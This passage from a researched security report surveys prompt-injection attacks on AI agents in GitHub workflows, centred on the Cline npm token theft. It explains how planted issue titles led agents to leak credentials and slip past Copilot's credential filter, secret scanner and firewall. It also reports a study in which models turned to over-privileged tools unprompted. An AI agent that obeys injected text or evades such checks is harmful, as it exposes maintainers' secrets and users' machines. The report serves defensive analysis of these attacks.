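The mistake gave the thief another eight days to use the token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. That account is somewhat simplified, because Cline had removed the issue sorter on February 9. If the token leaked through that workflow, as seems likely, the attacker stole it before the removal but didn't use it until February 17.

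### How strong is the link between the issue and the release?

Cline admits that its issue sorter was vulnerable, that it failed to revoke the npm token, and that someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0. Khan's tests showed that Claude would follow instructions in an issue title. The public log shows that a stranger opened an issue with instructions in its title in Cline's real repository. About five minutes later, the issue was closed and its title had become "user error". Bargury recovered the original title from the log after the issue disappeared from GitHub.

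The steps between the issue and the release are inferred. Khan noticed that Cline's nightly workflow had failed between January 31 and February 3 in a way characteristic of a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. He concluded that someone had probably planted files in the cache. He was less sure how they got in, but called the issue sorter the most obvious path.

The anonymous message is further evidence because its sender claimed to hold a working npm credential a week before someone used one. The message does not show how the sender obtained the credential or whether the sender also published the release.

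Bargury goes further than Khan and attributes, with "high confidence", both the theft of the credentials and the February release to the account that opened the issue. But a table in his working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), lists the claim that this account published the release as low confidence, because no direct evidence connects the two. An earlier draft in the same notes raises the possibility that a third person obtained the stolen tokens.

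The notes come from an investigation that Bargury carried out with an AI tool, and some early conclusions were later revised. The notes first listed it as moderately likely that Khan ran the hostile account. Khan denied this, though he confirmed that two other accounts in the investigation were his, and Bargury corrected the report. Correcting it was proper, but the need to do so is a reason not to rely too heavily on the confidence labels.

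Bargury's article is also imprecise about when the theft happened. It says the attacker compromised the publishing credentials when the issue was opened, at 03:51 UTC on January 28. But according to Khan, the nightly workflow ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, so a scheduled run could not have exposed the tokens to the attacker until January 29. The failures Khan noticed began two days after that.

Other sources differ on how firmly they connect Khan's attack to the stolen token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, an early analysis, says that nobody had publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. The Hacker News (2026) describes Khan's attack and says this is exactly what happened, but adds that it is unclear who was responsible. Cline's postmortem explains how an attacker could have used the issue sorter and the cache to reach the tokens, then says that a third party used the still-active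 npm token. Isbarov and colleagues cite that postmortem as an example of prompt injection leading to cache poisoning and credential theft.

Prompt injection is by far the most likely explanation for the theft. Someone attempted it in an issue title, where it could have worked, the nightly workflow showed signs of tampering within days, and the token used in February was one of the three available to that workflow. Without Cline's workflow logs, outsiders cannot confirm that Claude followed the instructions in that title. Who made the release is much less certain, because whoever stole the token could easily have passed it to someone else.

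### A "benign payload"?

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release, 2.2.3, only in its version number and one added script, which installed OpenClaw when a user installed Cline. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and access files on a user's machine. Cline calls the payload benign in its postmortem and says on its website that "no malicious code was delivered".

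Cline's advisory rates the release low severity, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the same version as malicious code. Both labels make some sense. OpenClaw is not malware, but the script installed it without the user's consent, and the person who published the release had no right to do so.

Users downloaded the version about 4,000 times, according to Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026). grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* treats this figure as a count of computers, but downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, as they were for postmark-mcp. The security company Socket puts the package's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so 4,000 is close to the normal number for a period of that length. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms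 that the script worked on some machines but doesn't show how many.

Opinions about the danger to those machines also vary. Likhith, writing for the security company StepSecurity, warns that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service with access to the user's keys and files, which could give an attacker a lasting foothold. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs considered the overall impact low because the installation did not set up or start that service, so the foothold would exist only if the user or another program started the service. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected versions before 2026.1.29, and the script requested the latest version, which should already have had the fix.

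Installing an agent still carries risk. grith points out that OpenClaw can itself run commands and read credentials, which users did not consider when they decided to trust Cline. Snyk quotes the researcher Yuval Zacharia as saying that an attacker who can send prompts to such an agent would not need custom malware, though nobody has reported that happening in this case.

Bargury thinks the harmless payload points to a researcher or bug hunter proving that the attack worked. The day before it attacked Cline, the same account had probed a New Relic test repository that invited bug hunters. Bargury's explanation fits the evidence reasonably well, but a bug hunter would normally stop before releasing software to thousands of strangers, as Wiz stopped in CodeBreach. If a different person made the release, the account's earlier activity is weak evidence of that person's motives.

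SafeDep notes that the attacker could just as easily have published an install script that stole credentials or gave them remote control of each machine. The script ran with the permissions of whoever installed the package, which on a developer's computer often include access to cloud keys and GitHub tokens. Cline's low severity rating applies to the script the attacker chose to publish, much as Amazon's rating of 5.1 applied to a prompt that never ran.

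The worst case would have been a malicious update to the VS Code extension. Cline had recently announced five million installations across editors, and many of them update automatically. Khan and Snyk both emphasize this risk, but it existed mainly before Cline replaced the marketplace tokens. If the attacker had stolen all three tokens around the end of January, they would have had more than a week to publish a harmful extension. By February 17 only the npm token still worked. Cline's audit and advisory indicate that neither the VS Code extension nor the JetBrains plugin was affected. Because the npm token covered only the CLI, the damage was limited to users of that package.

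### What Cline changed

Cline's immediate response was to remove the workflows in which agents handled issues and pull requests. It said it was working on a safer design for any future version, with tighter limits on privileges and secrets. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publish tokens. Release builds may take a few minutes longer as a result, but they no longer run files left by another workflow.

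After the release, Cline revoked the correct token and moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials. npm now verifies that a request comes from the project's approved GitHub workflow and gives that workflow temporary permission to publish. This leaves no long-lived token for a thief to save for later or a maintainer to overlook. Short-lived credentials alone would not stop malicious code already running inside the release workflow, so Cline's change to the cache also matters.

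Sources disagree about whether Cline used short-lived credentials before the attack. Its advisory presents them as a change made afterward, but Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases of the CLI had used them. They could both be partly right if Cline had already adopted the new method for its normal releases but left an old token active. Plate says maintainers who adopt short-lived credentials should also disable publishing with traditional tokens, since otherwise a thief can still use the older method.

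The difference between the two methods helped StepSecurity detect the attack. The attacker published version 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. California time. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged it 14 minutes later, partly because an ordinary user account had uploaded it and it lacked the usual cryptographic record linking a package to its source code and build. StepSecurity sells this kind of monitoring, but anyone could check both signs in npm's public data. The version remained available for almost eight hours after StepSecurity's system flagged it.

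npm has since changed two things that bear directly on this release. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that version 12 of its installer, available from July, no longer runs packages' install scripts by default. That would have blocked the script that installed OpenClaw, though an attacker with the same token could have put malicious code in the CLI itself, to run when the user started it. npm also offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it and completes a second login check, according to InfoQ (2026). If Cline's package had required that step, the stolen token alone would not have been enough to release version 2.3.0.

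## Review and issue-handling agents that exposed build secrets, 2025 to 2026

Cline's issue sorter had a common design. When a stranger opens an issue or pull request, a workflow automatically passes the stranger's text to an agent on a machine that holds the repository's secrets. Between December 2025 and November 2026, researchers found this design in workflows built on agents from Google, Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI, including several in the vendors' own repositories.

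### PromptPwnd, December 2025

Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido in December 2025, describes an attack on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. Google used a Gemini agent there to sort new issues. It could comment on and edit issues, and had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. Aikido tested the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. A planted issue got the agent to publish the Gemini key and the GitHub token in the issue's text, which anyone could have read in a public repository. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

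Google's workflow already had a standard protection against command injection, an older attack in which a workflow pastes a stranger's text into a command and the machine runs it as code. Google's workflow stored the issue's title and body separately from the command, so the machine could not run them as code. But the model still read them and followed the instructions they contained.

Other products had safer defaults. The Claude Code Action, which Cline used, and OpenAI's equivalent for Codex normally run only for people with write access to the repository. Maintainers can turn this restriction off, though for Codex they would also have to weaken a second setting before an attack could work. Daelman found that with the restriction off in the Claude action, it was almost always possible to leak a privileged GitHub token, even when the workflow did not copy an outsider's text into the prompt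 and Claude fetched it with its own tools. Keeping issue titles out of the prompt would therefore not have been enough to make Cline's issue sorter safe.

Aikido says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows of this kind, but does not name them. It had confirmed exploits for only some of the workflows it found, and some of the attacks required a collaborator's permissions. Daelman calls the work the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a build pipeline, but elsewhere in the same article he calls it one of the first. The second description fits better because the test was run on a private copy. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws, but it also released its detection rules for anyone to use.

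Cline's maintainers added their issue sorter later that month.

### Comment and Control, April 2026

On April 15, 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three widely used agents, two of which he had worked on with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) names the method after "command and control", the channel through which attackers usually direct hijacked machines. In these attacks, GitHub carried the instructions to the agent and the stolen credentials back to the attacker, so the attacker needed no server.

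| Product | Text the agent read | Secrets exposed | Where they surfaced | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | A comment on the pull request and the workflow's log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Issue body, partly hidden from human readers | GitHub and Copilot tokens | A file in the agent's pull request | $500 |

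Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It placed no limits on the tools Claude could use and passed Claude every credential in the workflow's environment. In the test, Claude reported the stolen credentials as if they were a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the workflow's log, which maintainers rarely read, so an attacker could have collected them there without leaving a trace in the pull request's discussion.

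GitHub limits this attack by withholding secrets, by default, from workflows that start on a fork's pull request. A fork is an outsider's own copy of the repository, and outsiders normally propose changes from one. Guan acknowledges this default but says that some projects give such workflows their secrets anyway, though he does not estimate how many. The default does not protect workflows that start on an issue, as Cline's did.

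### Copilot's additional defenses

GitHub Copilot Agent writes code to resolve an issue and submits it as a pull request. It starts only after somebody assigns it the issue, so a stranger cannot start it alone. In Guan's test, however, the person assigning the issue saw a harmless request, while the agent also received instructions hidden in GitHub's normal view of the page.

GitHub had added three protections around the model, and the attack got past all of them:

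- A filter removed sensitive credentials from the environment of the commands that Copilot ran. Other programs on the same machine still had them, and Copilot's commands could read them from there.
- A scanner checked Copilot's changes for secrets before they left the machine. It looked for known token formats and did not recognize the tokens in the form in which the agent had saved them.
- A firewall limited the agent's connections to approved sites. GitHub was one of these, and the agent sent the tokens there as part of its pull request.

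Khan had already found another way to show a maintainer one text and Copilot another. His *Copilot or Coconspirator* explains that an attacker could file a legitimate issue, wait for a maintainer to assign it, and immediately replace the text. The attacker could then restore the original wording and delete the altered version. Requiring a person to start the agent is a weak safeguard if the two may read different text. GitHub's fix of May 22, 2025 blocked a later step, in which an outsider's pull request to Copilot's branch could start a privileged workflow.

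### Bounties without advisories

All three companies accepted the reports and paid for them, but made fairly small changes. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and told the researchers that the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the one command used in the test and added security advice to the documentation. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added instructions to the agent's prompt and left its tools as they were. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's component would still work in principle with different text, but he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

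GitHub first closed the Copilot report, saying that it could not reproduce the attack and that the issue was known and posed no significant risk. Guan responded with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had built the credential filter to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report, described the problem as a known "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further. That description is reasonable, since the agent and the credentials shared a machine by design, but users who knew about the filter had reason to think it worked.

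*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), published in The Register, reported that none of the companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier in the public catalog of software flaws. Guan told Lyons he was certain some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Security scanners rely largely on CVEs to find outdated software, so these users might never learn that they should update.

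Anthropic had changed its code, and anyone on an older version lacked the change, though the companies could argue that a CVE suits a defect with a clear fix and that prompt injection has none. Users who pin a component to avoid a tampered release, as security companies often advise, depend more than others on being told when the pinned version becomes unsafe.

### Anthropic's warning and its example workflow

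In its documentation for the Claude Code Action, Anthropic marked as "RISKY" the setting that lets strangers start the agent, and told maintainers to use it only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as those that label issues. But RyotaK (2026) pointed out on June 1 in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's own example of an issue-sorting workflow had the setting turned on. A note in the example said the setting was required if people without write access create issues. Anthropic also used it in the public repository for Claude Code.

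RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, argues that even Anthropic's recommended use was unsafe. Permission to write to issues lets anyone who controls the agent edit or delete other people's issues. The agent also needs an Anthropic API key, which is a valuable secret. At the time, the action posted a summary of its work on a public page, so a hijacked agent could leak a secret without using any write permission.

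In Anthropic's defense, the default blocked users without write access, and maintainers had to turn that protection off deliberately. A warning like this is probably enough for an unusual setting that few people need. It is much less adequate when the tool's most obvious use is sorting issues on a public project, where most reports come from people without write access. Maintainers needed the risky setting for that, and many probably copied the official example without reading the security page. Anthropic's own engineers had the same documentation and still combined the setting with a valuable token.

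The warning about Claude Code Security Review is easier to defend, because a company can use the tool to check pull requests from its employees, whom it knows and presumably trusts. On a public project, though, the pull requests that most need a security review come from strangers.

### A gap in the default protection

Some projects that had not changed the setting were also at risk. Until January 2026, the Claude Code Action's check for write access automatically approved GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts that anyone can create. One of the action's two modes had no other check to stop them, so an outsider could start a workflow that its maintainers had reserved for trusted users.

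RyotaK found that a hijacked agent could disclose the credentials a workflow uses to prove its identity. An attacker could exchange these for a token with write access to the repository's code and workflows. Access to issues would thus have given an attacker access to everything in the repository. Cline's issue sorter similarly provided a path to tokens for publishing that the agent itself did not have.

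Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the Claude Code Action's own repository. An attacker who changed the action's code there could have reached every project that used its current version. RyotaK shows a test commit made by exploiting the flaw, but a tampered release remained hypothetical.

RyotaK reported the faulty check on January 12, and Anthropic fixed it on January 16. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* says that Anthropic patched the vulnerability within four days, but that covers only the faulty check. The weaknesses in the example workflow, reported on January 17, took far longer to fix. From February to April, Anthropic made several rounds of changes while RyotaK found ways around them. The action no longer posts the public summary by default. It also ignores issues and comments edited after a workflow has started, because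 an attacker with a stolen token for issues could otherwise have altered a trusted user's request before the agent read it.

Anthropic rated these flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800, including $1,000 for the bypasses. It had paid Guan's team $100 for the flaw it rated 9.4. The sources do not explain the difference, but Anthropic may have considered Guan's attack one that its review tool was not meant to withstand. RyotaK thinks companies generally offer researchers too little for finding supply-chain flaws.

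### Microsoft's report, June 2026

One of Anthropic's changes after RyotaK's reports was to remove secrets from the environment of any program that Claude Code starts. On June 5, Microsoft (2026) described a gap in this protection. Commands ran in a sandbox without the secrets, but the agent's file-reading tool ran inside the main program, which still had the Anthropic API key.

Microsoft's researchers tested this in a laboratory workflow that was open to strangers, which ensured that Anthropic's protection was active. Their planted text led the agent to read the key and write it out in an altered form. The alteration got the key past the model's tendency to withhold credentials and past GitHub's secret scanner. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29. Anthropic fixed it on May 5, in Claude Code 2.1.128, by blocking the tool from reading several sensitive system files.

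To find the flaw, the researchers first let an AI model explore the machine that ran the workflow, without giving it the source code, but an hour of this produced nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the action's code and directing its analysis. Anyone could have done the same, because that code is public.

In response to these three sets of findings, Anthropic first blocked one command, then removed secrets from other programs' environments, then restricted what the file tool could read. Each change closed one route to the secrets, but the secrets remained on the same machine as the agent, and there are probably other routes. By then, RyotaK had reported around 50 flaws that let an attacker get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

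According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, neither RyotaK's findings nor Microsoft's received a CVE, and maintainers had to update both Claude Code and the action because each update fixed only part of the problem. They would have had to learn this from researchers' articles or the press.

### Black Hat, August 2026

In August, researchers from Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that they examined each agent in its vendor's own GitHub repository. The vendors shipped similar default configurations to their customers, so the researchers expected other organizations to have the same weaknesses.

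In the attack on Claude Code, instructions in an issue let the researchers run code on the workflow's machine, read its files and take credentials for GitHub and Anthropic. According to SC Media, they later found another flaw that could leak data from the machine. Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316, a change from its handling of the earlier reports that gave scanners an identifier to check for. SC Media also reports that the flaw in Gemini CLI received the maximum severity score of 10.

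These results are evidence against blaming such leaks mainly on careless users. Google had repaired its issue-sorting workflow after PromptPwnd and changed its agent's prompt after Comment and Control, but its repository was vulnerable again. If the companies that make these agents cannot configure them safely for their own projects, volunteer maintainers using the same defaults are unlikely to do better.

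These attacks can also reach well beyond a repository. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how its researchers used a public issue to gain Editor access to a Google Cloud project, through a leaked credentials file and a faulty restriction on the Gemini agent's tools. An Editor can change or delete most of what a project contains. Aikido had listed a Google Cloud token among the secrets the Gemini agent could access, but had not tested what an attacker could do with a real one.

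In November, Worty and Madder reported in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026), with OpenAI's agreement, that they had gained control of the pipeline that publishes the official Codex package on npm.

### Attempts by real attackers

Nearly all of these findings come from tests. Aikido, Guan's team, RyotaK, Microsoft, Novee, Pillar and the two Codex researchers showed what an attacker could have done, but none reported a theft by someone else through the flaw they had found. The clearest real case is still Cline, where RyotaK says someone exploited a similar misconfiguration. Other cases may have gone unnoticed, because a secret can leak through a workflow log and an attacker can delete or rewrite an issue afterward.

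Microsoft began its research after seeing attackers attempt prompt injection in public repositories whose workflows used agents from several vendors. In one case, someone filed an issue on a copy of a major open-source documentation project, where an agent handled every new issue and could propose changes. The issue looked like a request for a diagnostic feature, and the agent found the right page and added hidden code intended to steal visitors' login sessions. The code could have harmed visitors only if a person or another automated job had merged the change. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to rehearse.

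That attacker did not need to steal a secret, because the agent's permission to propose changes was enough to submit malicious code to the maintainers under the name of a tool they trusted.

*Claude Code Action Hijack*, by Vazquez-Elsayed, also mentions an autonomous bot called HackerBot-Claw, which probed for similar misconfigurations in projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The article, published on the blog of Tenki, which sells a code review tool, puts the bot's activity in the same class as the Cline incident, although probing a project is weaker evidence than a theft.

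*What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes research by the security company Radware on a September 2026 campaign against public projects. Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 repositories. Most of these posts appeared within 43 minutes on September 1. In two cases, Radware found signs that hidden commands had run, but it could not tell whether the attacker had altered any code.

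The campaign used ordinary command injection, which does not require an AI agent. It worked only where a workflow pasted a stranger's text directly into a command. Maintainers can avoid this by storing the text separately, as Google had done in its Gemini workflow. That precaution did not stop Aikido's prompt injection, so a similar campaign against agents could also reach projects that were protected against command injection.

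## Why write rights enlarge the damage

An outsider who hijacks an agent can do only what the agent and its credentials allow. In the most damaging cases, the outsider could change something that other people relied on. The table compares nine public cases.

| Case | Who could supply the text or tool | Credential in reach | Stolen or used in place | Write right that mattered | Confirmed reach | Possible reach |
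|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | Anyone with a GitHub account | The owner's GitHub token | Used in place | Opening a public pull request | Researchers' own test data | Every private repository the token covers |
| Supabase, mid-2025 | Any customer filing a ticket | A key to the whole database | Used in place, exposing other tokens | Adding a message to a ticket | A demonstration | All the project's data |
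| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Anyone opening a pull request | The build service's GitHub token | Stolen | Committing code | A release with a prompt that never ran | Users' files and cloud resources |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | The copycat package's developer | Permission to send the user's email | Used in place | Sending email | A malicious version on npm | About 300 organizations, by Koi's estimate |
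| Cline, February 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account | Publish tokens, through a shared cache | Stolen, most likely through the agent | Writing to the cache, then publishing | About 4,000 downloads | An extension with millions of installations |
| Sentry, June 2026 | Anyone with a public key | The developer's own logins | Reached but not taken | Running commands | Test code at over 100 organizations, according to Tenet | Theft of cloud keys and GitHub tokens |
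| GitLost, July 2026 | Someone filing a public issue | A token that reads private repositories | Used in place | Posting a comment through a separate job | One nearly empty test file | Every private repository the token covers |
| Azure DevOps, July 2026 | Anyone able to open a pull request | The reviewer's own access | Used in place | Commenting, approving, starting pipelines | A demonstration | Any project open to the reviewer |
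| Cursor marketplace, October 2026 | An attacker with a supplier's key | A credential for the marketplace's cache | Stolen | Replacing an extension | At most 5,000 users | Lasting access to their machines |

Four of these attacks were real (Amazon Q, postmark-mcp, Cline and Cursor), and researchers staged the other five. All four real attacks reached users through a downloadable package or extension. Attackers may prefer this route because it reaches so many people, but these attacks are also easier to discover, since anyone can download a release and inspect it. Someone who copies a private repository through another person's agent may leave nothing for outsiders to find. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often each kind of attack happens.

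### What writing adds to reading

Attackers who want private data need a way to receive it, and a right to write often provides one. In Invariant Labs' demonstration with GitHub's MCP server, it was the right to open a pull request. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that use AI components and judged 496 exploitable by outsiders, based on the workflows' code and not on live attacks. GitHub itself was the most common route. In 391 of the 496 workflows, or 78.8 percent, the outsider's text could influence an operation that writes to GitHub or calls its programming interface. Only four involved an outgoing network connection, though the categories overlap, and many of the 307 workflows that could run commands or other tools could probably reach the network too.

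Write rights also let an attacker destroy data and cloud resources. The prompt in the Amazon Q extension was meant to make an agent delete both users' files and their cloud resources. Unlike copying a database, deleting it can halt a business until staff restore a backup, and the same credential may let the attacker delete the backup too. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server includes tools for deleting files and workflow logs. Deleting logs would make it harder to find out what else a hijacked agent had done.

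An agent's changes remain after its session ends. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the agent approved the pull request that its user was supposed to be reviewing. That approval looks like the reviewer's own decision and stays in place after the agent is closed, so someone has to notice and reverse it, preferably before anyone merges the change. Changes to files that agents treat as standing instructions are especially serious because they can affect later sessions. Isbarov and colleagues found that review agents gave such files the authority of a maintainer's instructions even when the files came from an outsider's unmerged pull request.

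A minor write right can also give an attacker a way to reach stronger credentials. Cline's issue sorter could not change the project's code, but it could write to a shared cache, and an attacker could use that to reach three publish tokens.

Finally, the right to publish lets an attack reach people who never used the hijacked system. The attacker in the Cursor case replaced one extension in the marketplace, and Cursor's automatic updates could then deliver it to users who had not opened a suspicious file or connected their agents to anything new.

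### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Outsiders can usually try more than once. Suppose each attempt to hijack an agent succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If a better model reduces the success rate per attempt to 0.1 percent, the attacker's chance falls to about 10 percent, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63 percent. The 720 failed attempts against recent Claude models do not rule out a success rate of 0.4 percent, which would give an attacker who makes 100 attempts a 33 percent chance of at least one success.

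These figures are only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack scenario five times, and on GitHub all five runs of a scenario had the same outcome. If an attack that fails once always fails, sending it 100 times is no better than sending it once. An attacker can also learn from failures and change the wording, as Noma's researchers did in GitLost, which may make later attempts more likely to succeed. But maintainers may notice a flood of odd issues and turn the agent off.

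The formula also leaves out how much harm a successful attack does. An attacker can raise n by filing more issues but cannot simply add permissions to a token. The people who set up the agent usually have more control over what it can reach if hijacked than over how many people try to hijack it.

### A token for one repository and a publish token

Suppose two agents each have a 10 percent chance of being hijacked. One has a token that can change a single repository, and the other has a publish token for a package as popular as Cline's. If an attacker hijacks the first, the maintainers of one project have to find and undo the changes. If an attacker hijacks the second, users might download a malicious release 4,000 times before anyone withdraws it. With a 10 percent chance of that happening, the expected number of malicious downloads is 400.

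Damage to a repository is also easier to repair than damage from a published release. A repository normally keeps its earlier versions, so a maintainer can restore the code. Withdrawing a release stops new installations, but everyone who has already installed it must remove it and may have to replace every credential on the machine.

The number of resources a token covers is therefore a poor guide to the damage it can do. The npm token in the Cline attack worked for only one package. An attacker could have used the two marketplace tokens, which Cline replaced in time, to reach far more people through the editor extensions. Cline has since said that its VS Code extension has 11 million users.

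Even a token with write access to only one repository can let its holder publish software if the project releases its code automatically. The attacker in the Amazon Q case needed only to commit code, because Amazon's release process then delivered it to users. To judge the risk of such a token, maintainers have to know what happens after a commit and who has to approve it.

### When read access is enough

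An agent with no write rights can still leak data if the data has any other way out. In GitLost the agent's token was read-only, but another job posted what the agent wrote. This arrangement is common. Wang and colleagues found 496 exploitable workflows, and in 419 of them a later step acted on the model's answer. In OpenAI's Codex repository, for example, Codex chose labels for issues and a separate job applied them. A list of the agent's own permissions would not include the second job's right to edit issues.

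Credentials can also leak through a connection that the agent needs to work. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, describes a flaw in Claude Code that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. A setting in a malicious project could redirect the agent's requests, including the developer's Anthropic API key, to an attacker's server before the developer saw a prompt asking whether to trust the project. The attacker did not need the agent to write anything. Anthropic had fixed the flaw by the end of 2025.

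GitGuardian argues that tricking an agent only starts an incident, and that the agent's access determines how bad it gets. It cites three disclosures from 2026: the Claude Code flaw, the Amazon Q flaw that started programs from a project's configuration file, and GitLost. These support the general point about access but are weaker evidence about write rights. In the first two, the main danger was that an attacker could steal a credential and use it for anything it allowed. Similarly, the Cursor attack began with a read-only key that exposed stronger credentials.

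Some harm from reading is also permanent. A maintainer can undo a bad commit, but nobody can make a published salary private again.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, take account of both kinds of risk in a proposed system for pricing agents' permissions. They suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing who may do what. The weights reflect what an operation can change. To cover leaks, the system also tracks whether a session has involved untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that can send data out or change something. The price of further access is multiplied by

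s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of these three properties present. With one property the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the agent is willing to pay. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the access that introduced it, because the agent may still have the private data it has read. The weights are policy choices, not estimates of loss, and the researchers have not tested how well the system works in practice.

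### When a narrow token is not enough

The token permissions of Cline's issue sorter did not cover the cache, so someone who checked only the token would have concluded that the agent could do little harm.

Parkinson and colleagues use the term effective authority for everything an agent can cause a system to do, directly or through the credentials and tool servers it can reach. Effective authority is the relevant measure of an agent's power, but it is hard to determine in advance. Isbarov and colleagues tried 69 possible attack routes in real GitHub workflows. Fourteen worked, and limits on the machine or its network blocked the rest. One of the successful attacks took a GitHub token that a standard component had left on the machine. They also tested three established simulators, which imitate an agent's tools without running a real workflow. The best simulator missed 10 of the 14 successful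 attacks and the other two missed all 14, mainly because they did not reproduce the files and settings of a real build machine.

Write rights can also be nearly harmless, as when an agent can only add labels. Many of the workflows in the study by Wang and colleagues have write rights, but the study counts labels and comments as write operations. The danger depends on whether a person or program later acts on what the agent writes. People can ignore a wrong label, but a release workflow runs the files it loads from a cache.

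### How much access agents have

Parkinson and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the open issues in one repository. The job needs two read-only tools. If the user has connected GitHub's MCP server with a broad, older type of token, the agent has about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* counted more than 90 tools in the same server in November 2025. The two counts may cover different versions or use different counting methods. The earlier source also reports that most programs that run agents offered no easy way to limit the tools, and nearly all enabled new tools automatically when a server added them.

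For *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found network operations in 1,438, system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237, and file operations in 613. These counts show that broad access is common but not that it is excessive, since a tool that fetches weather forecasts has to use the network.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, came closer to measuring unneeded access. They cataloged 21,097 MCP servers and examined 4,806 in more detail. Of those, 787 (16.4 percent) could access files even though their main purpose was something else. That is only a rough warning sign, because a server that stores an agent's notes, for example, has a good reason to save files.

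A server on the user's own machine typically runs with all of the user's file permissions. Approving one tool call does not narrow those permissions, so a tool meant for one project may be able to read keys stored elsewhere. Researchers tested selected tools by placing a fake credential outside the area that the tool should need, and confirmed 150 cases of excessive access. In a typical test, the tool returned the credential when it ran normally but not when it ran in a sandbox, where its legitimate function still worked. The researchers assumed that an attacker could get the agent to make the harmful call, so the 150 cases do not measure how often a model would make it.

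Parkinson and colleagues cite two older figures which suggest that excess permissions were a problem before agents. In 2022 Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Microsoft reported in 2023 that the accounts and programs in its analysis of cloud services used only 1 percent of the permissions they had. Neither study measured AI agents, but agents often receive access through the same systems.

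Agents may use surplus permissions that people and conventional programs mostly leave unused. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three modest tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools could do the job, but the modest ones sometimes returned temporary errors. Six of the models used a powerful tool in more than 30 percent of tasks before they had tried all the modest ones. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were the only models that did so in less than 10 percent. Errors made models more likely to turn to powerful tools. GPT-5.2 started with one in only 5 tasks, but in 13 it switched to a powerful tool after trying one modest tool, and in 35 after trying two.

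In October 2026, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reported results for eight models on the same tasks. Telling the models each tool's level of privilege reduced needless use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. For most models, though, the main effect was to delay switching to those tools until they had tried less powerful ones. The tests involved no attacker, and several of the models now have stronger successors.

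### Secrets within reach

An agent can also use credentials that nobody meant to give it, if they are stored where it can read them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. GitGuardian also reports finding 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and it confirmed that 2,117 of them (about 9 percent) still worked. Some of the others may also have been valid, because GitGuardian cannot test every type of secret.

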